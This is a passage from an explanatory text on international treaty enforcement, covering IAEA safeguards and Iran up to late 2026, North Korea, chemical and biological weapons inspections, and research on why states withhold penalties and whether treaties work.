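The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has stronger rights to check on governments than any of the bodies described so far. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, measure the uranium and plutonium there, and install cameras and seals. Its governing board can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. But inspectors cannot force their way into a building, and the board cannot impose sanctions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has the formal right to demand access to almost any site, but no government has ever asked it to use that right.

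### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains that Article III also requires these members to accept comprehensive safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA cannot impose these safeguards on states outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

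Under its safeguards agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors can check what it has declared, but they can't use the declaration to find what it has left out. Governments and the Agency have also disagreed about when a new plant must be declared. The original rule required a description of the plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since the 1990s the Agency has asked for one as soon as a government decides to build. Iran accepted this change in 2003 and later stopped applying it, which the Agency says no state can do on its own.

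The next step is bookkeeping. For any period, the material missing from a plant is

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A plant that opens with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 512 kg, then 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. The gap does not prove theft, because some material sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. The error matters most in large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved material between their visits.

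Routine inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency cover agreed points at declared sites. A government may reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced ones assigned to it. If the Agency suspects something at another location, it can request a special inspection, and its board can declare that access is urgent, but inspectors cannot enter if the government still refuses.

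After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it on a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the Agency approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with such hidden work. A state that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and must let inspectors into other locations at about 24 hours' notice. Inspectors often take swabs, because a few specks of dust can reveal enriched uranium. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but the NPT does not require it. The IAEA (2025) records that Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 until it stopped in February 2021.

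According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors who find a violation should report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors for a formal finding. The Board consists of 35 governments, which decide by majority vote without a veto. It must call on the state to correct the violation and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are small. If the state does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the Agency's assistance (Fisher, 2023), and it can demand the return of equipment the Agency supplied. In 2007 it froze or cut nearly half of the Agency's aid projects in Iran, but Iran's enrichment plants did not depend on them.

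### Iran's hidden plants

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was for enriching uranium, or raising its share of the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent of that isotope and weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce either.

Under the 180-day rule, Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. It had no such excuse for the uranium it had secretly imported in 1991 or the centrifuges it had tested with undeclared material. Inspectors established these breaches in 2003, but the Board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension of enrichment. The Board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006,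 three and a half years after the exiles' announcement.

Russia and China did not block action this time, and the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. Iran kept enriching and built another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which American, British and French leaders exposed in 2009. The United States and the European Union then added sanctions on oil and banking, which hurt Iran's economy much more than the UN measures had.

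In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

The negotiators also kept any one permanent member from blocking the return of sanctions. If any participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran. But under the Council's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), all its provisions would lapse ten years after the deal's adoption day, in October 2025.

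The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. Under the inequality based on Iklé's argument, a penalty deters a breach only if the state can avoid the penalty by complying, but after 2018 Iran faced much of the penalty whether or not it complied.

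### The finding of June 2025

By then Iran also faced a separate investigation, which Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) describe in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. It opened in 2019, after a pause while the deal was in effect, and concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at four locations that Iran had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. Iran answered the last by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

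The Agency reported its conclusions to the Board on 31 May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the report contained clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 governments voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained. China and Russia were among those opposed.

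The Board did not send the case to the Security Council immediately. According to the sponsors' statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the resolution deferred the timing and content of the report that the Statute requires. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. It told the Agency that the plant was at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

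Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to begin a serious escalation that culminated in the strikes. The dates alone do not show that the finding caused the strikes. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. But the finding made the attack easier to defend in public and gave Iran a reason to treat the inspectors as part of the campaign against it. In late June, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA and complained that the Agency had not condemned the attacks.

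### What inspectors could still see

The IAEA does not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. Its last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the Agency's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg. That is why its Director General, Rafael Grossi, speaks of up to ten bombs if Iran enriched the material further. Inspectors should check such a stockpile every month. When the bombing started, Iran told the Agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and promised to explain them later.

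Access to other sites came and went:

| Period | Inspectors' access in Iran |
|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Regular visits to declared plants, without the Additional Protocol |
| Late June 2025 | Iran suspends cooperation |
| By November 2025 | Visits to many undamaged sites, none to the bombed ones |
| June to early September 2026 | No access to any declared site |
| 12–15 September 2026 | One inspection, at the Bushehr power plant |
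| November 2026 | Still no access to the bombed sites or the new Isfahan plant |

Several attempts to restore inspections failed. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for inspectors to return to the bombed sites. Iran cancelled the agreement that November when the Board passed another resolution criticizing it, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections did not take place, and by September American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire again.

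Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the Agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also worried that others might misuse confidential information from inspections, and mentioned an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments reply that no technical or safety reason prevents a visit and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

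Iran clearly has reason to fear attack, since two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that were under IAEA safeguards. A list of where it has moved its uranium would help anyone planning another strike. But Iran's foreign ministry goes too far in blaming the attacks for all the "non-compliance", as reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant the day before the bombing, for conduct going back to 2019.

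### Sanctions that returned without a vote

Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 mechanism before it expired, filing a complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's 15 votes. The six older resolutions, including the order to stop enriching uranium, came back into force on 27 September.

Russia and China call the return of sanctions invalid and say the Council's work on Iran ended when the deal's provisions lapsed on 18 October 2025. They could not block the return, but they have since weakened the sanctions, because parts of the system still need the Council's votes. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the mandate for a panel of experts meant to investigate how states and companies evade the sanctions, although 11 members supported it. The United States accused them of acting "to stifle reporting that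 implicates their own activities", according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China replied in the General Assembly that the United States had caused the impasse by leaving the deal and striking Iran twice during negotiations.

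Eight days before that veto, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, a step it had put off in June 2025. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Sanctions had passed in 2006 because both governments were then willing to vote for them.

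The Council met to discuss the case on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), while Russia denied that the meeting was legal. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections of bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them.

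### North Korea leaves the treaty

Iran could also leave the NPT. Members of its parliament submitted a bill to do so in September 2026, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

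North Korea is the only state to have tried to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

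A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. NPT members have never settled whether this was lawful. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons only after the country's nuclear test in October 2006, when the most useful time for a penalty had passed.

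### Chemical inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its parties, including the great powers. OPCW inspectors check chemical factories and have watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, the last of which the United States eliminated in 2023.

The Convention also allows inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can demand a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of them, three-quarters, vote against it within 12 hours.

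No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accused government can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, which may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. It can also negotiate over what they see in order to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The accusing government has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies work, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would look innocent. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018 with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, Britain did not request a challenge inspection. It asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to confirm which chemical was used, and more than 20 allied governments joined it in expelling Russian diplomats.

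### Who used gas in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed under OPCW supervision. Attacks continued, many with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully keep for other uses.

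An OPCW team investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but its mandate did not let it say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The joint team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later in 2017.

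In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers in Syria, which moved the job to a body where Russia had no veto. A new OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out attacks in 2017 and 2018, including the chlorine attack on Douma that killed 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected its conclusions.

In April 2021 the OPCW's member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to a member. The suspension embarrassed President Bashar al-Assad's government but took away nothing it needed, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors return and visit sites, including some that Assad's government had never declared.

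Russia suffered a similar setback in November 2023, when it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania took the three seats open to eastern European states. Many governments were angry about the invasion of Ukraine, where Russia has also faced accusations of using tear gas and a choking agent against soldiers. The election result was not a finding that Russia had breached the treaty, and Russia remained a full party with a vote in the yearly conference of all members. It lost only some of its influence over the organisation's work.

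### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, joined and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders had no right to check, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

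From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches, all run by a new organisation in The Hague. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could fix it. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a violator but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against germ weapons. That September the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects that inspectors would certainly have asked about.

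The technical part of this objection is strong. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms of plutonium, because it is scarce and hard to make. But a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a few cells within days, destroy it before a visit, and use the same equipment to make vaccines. European supporters of the protocol thought visits would make cheating harder to hide and give governments a way to clear up suspicions, though they did not expect certainty. The United States was not the only obstacle, because other countries, including China and Iran, disputed how intrusive the visits should be and whether states could keep their export controls.

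The lack of trusted inspectors became a problem in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was helping Ukraine develop biological weapons and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Most governments had seen no evidence for the charge. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained. No standing body could have gone to the laboratories and reported what was there.

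### Punishment and warning

One reading of this record is that inspection failed because violators escaped punishment. The Board's formal findings since 1991 offer some support:

| State | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors dismantled its programme under UN orders after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | No penalty; a new government had reported its predecessor's violation |
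| North Korea | 1993 | No sanctions at the time; tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | No penalty; it had already agreed to give up its programme |
| Iran | 2005 | UN sanctions from 2006, then the 2015 deal |
| Syria | 2011 | No action by the Security Council |
| Iran | 2025 | Reported in 2026; the Council has imposed nothing new |

The Syrian case concerned a reactor that Israel had destroyed in 2007, before the Agency knew it existed. The UN penalized only Iraq and Iran for nuclear breaches within about a year of a finding against them, and Iraq had just lost a war.

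Iran has faced years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns over its nuclear programme. The bombing badly damaged its nuclear plants but also ended the inspections. After several resolutions by the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board, Iran produced more enriched uranium or withdrew cooperation. It limited its programme most when other governments offered sanctions relief in return and inspectors could verify the limits.

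The opposing view is that inspection was meant to give warning, and it did. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and of the states that joined the NPT promising not to build them, only North Korea has tested one. The Agency cannot take all the credit, because many governments never wanted nuclear weapons, and American pressure did more than inspection to end South Korea's and Taiwan's programmes. But a government is more likely to keep its promise if it has good evidence that its neighbours are keeping theirs.

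Whether a warning is useful depends on how much time it leaves. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. With monthly checks, other governments could expect about 11 months' notice. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran was one or two weeks away, so it could in principle have produced the uranium between two monthly visits. Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a working weapon, but it could have done much of that work in a small hidden workshop. Since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to give even that much notice about the missing stockpile.

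The argument that inspectors provide useful warning therefore holds better for Iran up to 2021 than for the years since. It also holds well for North Korea, where inspectors raised the alarm 13 years before the first test, though governments failed to make use of the warning. Governments have also ignored inspectors' reassurance, as they did over Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search found no such programme either.

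## Why states withhold enforcement powers

Governments have given very different powers to the bodies that oversee health, aviation, radio and weapons rules. The last column of this table uses the inequality based on Iklé's argument. Breaking a rule is worthwhile if the gain (B) is larger than the chance of detection (p) times the chance that others agree it was a breach and act (q) times the loss they impose (L).

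| Rules | Who detects a breach | Who can find a breach | Who can impose a cost | How a state leaves | Weakest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO outbreak rules | Governments reporting on themselves; WHO staff using unofficial sources | Nobody | Nobody | No exit clause in WHO's Constitution, but the United States left on a year's notice | q |
| Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | Governments reporting on themselves | Nobody | Nobody, except through contracts with companies | A year's notice, after two years | q |
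| Aviation safety | ICAO's auditors; foreign regulators | ICAO's auditors; foreign regulators | Other governments, by restricting airlines | A year's notice | L, for states with few routes |
| Radio spectrum | Governments whose users suffer interference | The Radio Regulations Board | ITU's staff, but only by changing the register | A year's notice | L |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors, mainly at declared sites | The IAEA's Board, by majority | The Security Council, unless a permanent member objects; individual governments | Three months' notice | q |
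| Chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors, mainly at declared sites | The OPCW's member governments | The same as for nuclear safeguards | 90 days' notice | p, at undeclared sites |

The last column is a rough judgement because one set of rules can fail in more than one way. For example, a government that bans travellers announces the ban, so p is close to 1, but a government that hides an outbreak may never be accused.

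In most of these fields, governments let international staff look for breaches. They are less willing to let anyone declare a breach, and other governments control any serious penalty.

### Control at home and rivals abroad

A government that accepts outside authority loses some freedom to decide, which political scientists call a sovereignty cost. The loss is small if an organisation only gives advice. It grows if the rules are binding and precise, and grows further if someone other than the government interprets or enforces them. Governments can limit the loss by choosing "soft law", rules that are vague, non-binding or open to each state's own interpretation. Soft law is also quicker to negotiate and easier to change when nobody knows how a problem will develop.

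Sovereignty costs explain why the Pandemic Agreement denies WHO any power over national policy, and why states let ICAO write detailed rules on runway lighting, which take little control away from governments. But they explain arms control poorly. Few decisions matter more to a state than how it defends itself, yet most states let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, even though they have never given WHO the right to investigate an outbreak.

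One reason states grant inspection powers in some fields and withhold them in others is that the benefits of inspection differ. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that in disarmament every state has an interest in making sure no state breaks its commitments, which makes independent inspection important. A hidden outbreak can also harm every state, but a government is more likely to fear for its survival if a neighbour is hiding a nuclear weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their allies to accept nuclear inspections, but no great power has pushed as hard for inspections of outbreaks.

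The need for inspectors also varies. Dai contrasts the nuclear treaty, whose organisation does its own inspections, with human rights treaties, most of which have no comparable system. Radio rules need few inspectors because people notice when their signal fails.

Governments also worry, with some reason, that rivals will use an international body against them. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers reported in 1999. Iran's complaint that others might misuse confidential information from inspections is therefore plausible, though it also serves Iran's interests, since some of its uranium is missing.

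Negotiations are better evidence of states' fear of rivals than complaints by states already under accusation. In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty that would allow inspections almost anywhere at short notice. By 1991, when a treaty looked likely, it wanted more protection for its own secret sites. The final text gave the accused government time to prepare and a say in what the inspectors would see. Despite this fear, states have accepted majority votes on the IAEA's Board, where a state's friends cannot veto a finding that it is in breach.

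### Who would bear the penalty

States disagree about which breaches deserve punishment. During negotiations over the pandemic treaty, a German minister wanted sanctions for hiding outbreaks, while developing countries wanted firm duties to share vaccines. Rich countries would mostly have escaped the sanctions because they have the laboratories to report outbreaks on time, and poor countries had few vaccines to hoard. Each side had reason to support penalties for the other's likely breaches, and the treaty ended up with no penalties for either.

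*Navigating Hurdles*, a review of obstacles to the pandemic treaty, warns that poorer countries might struggle to meet their obligations, but it also cites Jiang and Kumah, who argued that a draft without penalties or incentives could preserve health inequalities. Faviero and colleagues suggested linking compliance to the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of countries' economies. That would put pressure on governments that need loans, but it would do little to stop rich countries that don't need them from imposing travel bans.

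Equal obligations make strong rules easier to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds all its parties equally, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Countries such as India refused to join the NPT partly for that reason. Even so, no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Convention.

Domestic politics can stop an agreement that a government supports. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed, by 51 votes to 48. A leader may also gain support by attacking a distant organisation, as Milei did when he blamed WHO for a lockdown that the previous Argentine government had ordered. Domestic pressure can also encourage a government to comply. Thai airlines wanted new routes to Japan, which gave their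 government a reason to repair its safety oversight.

Powerful states have the most freedom to refuse enforcement powers to international bodies. The five permanent members of the Security Council protected themselves with the veto in 1945, and the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Powerful states still accept binding rules if they expect to gain more than they lose. All five permanent members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States helped design the World Trade Organization's court-like system for settling disputes.

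### Penalties hurt more than the violator

Governments can make their promises more credible by making an agreement a formal treaty, requiring disputes to go to a tribunal, and monitoring compliance (Guzman 2003). Each gives a government more to lose by breaking the agreement. States often leave these measures out, partly because a penalty between states usually destroys something of value. A country that stops trading with a violator, for example, loses that trade too.

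Suppose two governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them will break their agreement, and that a breach would cause a joint loss of 5. Their expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1. A trade penalty would cut the chance of a breach to 10 per cent, but if a breach happened, the penalty would raise their joint loss by 8, to 13. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, so they do better without the penalty. It would be worth including only if it cut the chance of a breach below about 7.7 per cent.

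A fine is less wasteful, because the violator's money goes to someone else. It works only if somebody can collect it.

### Strict rules or many members

According to Anthony Rizk's report on a 2023 workshop about pandemic rules, Fuad Zarbiyev, an international lawyer in Geneva, described a "compliance trilemma": a treaty can combine any two of ambitious rules, high compliance and wide participation, but not all three. Nearly every state is party to WHO's outbreak rules, which set fairly ambitious duties that many states have not met.

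The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emissions limits for developed countries, shows how trying to enforce ambitious rules can reduce participation. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would lose 130 million from its allowance for the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, avoided the penalty by withdrawing in December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended.

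The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target, and nearly every state joined. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* (2024) places the agreement among newer environmental treaties that left out the enforcement elements of earlier ones such as the Kyoto Protocol. The chapter recommends a similar approach for pandemics, with regular reviews and practical help for governments that fall behind.

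### Help or punishment

The idea that help works better than punishment owes much to Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Abram Chayes knew the limits of enforcement well because he had been one of Nicaragua's lawyers in its case against the United States. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argued that states generally mean to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and because reconsidering every obligation each time it applied would take officials a lot of time and effort.

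Chayes and Chayes argued that most treaty breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat, such as an unclear rule, a government without the staff or money to apply it, or domestic changes that take longer than expected. Because punishment removes none of these causes, they preferred what became known as the managerial approach, which relies on clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and discussion with the state that has fallen behind. They also thought a treaty could succeed without perfect compliance, as long as breaches stayed at a level the other parties could accept.

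Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States may comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs et al. measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but also make cheating more tempting.

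The inequality shows why. If the chance of detection is 0.9 and the chance of a joint response is 0.3, the loss must exceed B ÷ 0.27 to deter a breach, where B is the gain from cheating. The other states must therefore threaten a loss of more than about 3.7 for a shallow rule with a gain of 1, and more than about 37 for a deep rule with a gain of 10.

In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between the depth of cooperation and the extent of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This supports the claim that deep agreements tend to include enforcement, but it doesn't prove that enforcement made states comply.

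The managerial explanation did poorly in a test on the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement to reduce air pollution in Europe. The parties agreed on what the text meant and had enough time to meet their targets, and states with greater political capacity did not comply more. But most of these countries had working ministries and reliable statistics, so the result is weaker evidence about countries that lack laboratories.

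The outbreak rules provide evidence for both sides. A shortage of money helps to explain why Guinea detected Ebola late, but not why Canada banned travellers in 2026. Help is also unlikely to stop a government that jams its neighbours' satellite navigation for military reasons.

High compliance can mislead when the obligation is shallow, as with the self-assessment questionnaires that states fill in under the outbreak rules. According to *Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, 127 states sent WHO their annual self-assessments in 2016, and 189 of the 196 parties did so in 2018. But governments scored themselves an estimated 20 per cent higher than outside evaluators did, and the self-assessed scores did not predict well how countries would cope with COVID-19.

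### What 224 studies found

The broadest test of treaty design is a study by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. They used methods from medical research to combine earlier studies of treaties between more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a joint statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

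Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the results:

| Type of treaty or feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance treaties | Consistently achieved their aims |
| Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties | No measurable effect overall |
| Enforcement mechanisms, outside trade and finance | The only design choice that might improve results |
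| Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms, outside trade and finance | No association with better results |

The researchers counted a mechanism as enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned in advance to compare treaties by type of enforcement, so they are less likely to have searched the data until a pattern appeared.

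Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This suggests that penalties alone don't explain the World Trade Organization's success. Governments and exporters may comply because they want access to each other's markets. Treaties from smaller negotiations also tended to have larger effects, which is consistent with the trilemma.

The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. This lets them combine studies of torture with studies of tariffs, but it measures how clearly an effect differs from zero more than how large it is. For example, a 1 per cent improvement with a standard error of 0.25 points would have a Z of 4, while a 20 per cent improvement with a standard error of 10 points would have a Z of only 2.

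States also choose where to put enforcement clauses. The study's estimate of the effect of enforcement will be too high if states add these clauses when everyone already intends to comply, and too low if, as Downs and colleagues suggest, they save them for rules that are tempting to break. It is hard to know which error is larger.

Some of the estimates depend on difficult comparisons. The study linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Every UN member except the United States has ratified that treaty, most within a few years, so there are few non-ratifying states to compare them with. Studies can also err in the treaties' favour. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that newer research finding benefits from human rights treaties may have mistaken long-term trends for effects of ratification.

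Other research supports the trade result. Yotov and co-authors (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found that, on average, the World Trade Organization and its predecessor increased trade. But the estimates depended strongly on each study's methods.

### Pressure without sanctions

In April 2023, the officials leading the pandemic treaty negotiations cited the PNAS study in a commentary in *The Lancet*, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL Research Cited In A 2023 The Lancet Commentary By INB Bureau*. Poirier and Hoffman had concluded that new treaties outside trade and finance were unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Six months after the commentary, the draft treaty no longer guaranteed even a non-punitive compliance committee.

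Other researchers thought negotiators should look beyond sanctions. *Increasing compliance with international pandemic law* (Kavanagh, Wenham and colleagues, 2023), also in *The Lancet*, reviews research on human rights, trade, finance, tobacco and environmental law to find out why states comply without sanctions. It sorts compliance mechanisms into three models. In a "police patrol", monitors routinely look for breaches. In a "fire alarm", people affected by a breach can report it. A "community organiser" brings officials and other groups together to build support for the rules. The article proposes six mechanisms and finds that existing and planned health law used only a few of those that had worked elsewhere.

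Their article draws on other people's studies and does not measure how much difference each mechanism would make in a pandemic. Its findings also partly conflict with those of the PNAS study, which found no clear benefit from complaint and oversight mechanisms. Both could be right if such mechanisms work in some countries but not on average. For example, a campaign group can use a critical report to pressure an elected government but may be unable to pressure a dictatorship.

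*International pandemic governance need not prioritize compliance and sanctions* (Eccleston-Turner et al., 2023) calls for any compliance measures to be part of wider efforts to make the rules work fairly in every member state. The case for independent monitoring drew on a review of 11 existing systems and more than 40 interviews, according to the Columbia Mailman School of Public Health. Better monitoring would raise p but leave q and L mostly unchanged.

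Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement adopted little of this advice. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025) notes that they removed the word "compliance" from the text and settled on "monitoring implementation". For now, the only firm requirement is periodic reporting, and the parties must still decide what the reports will contain.

### Fines in the European Union

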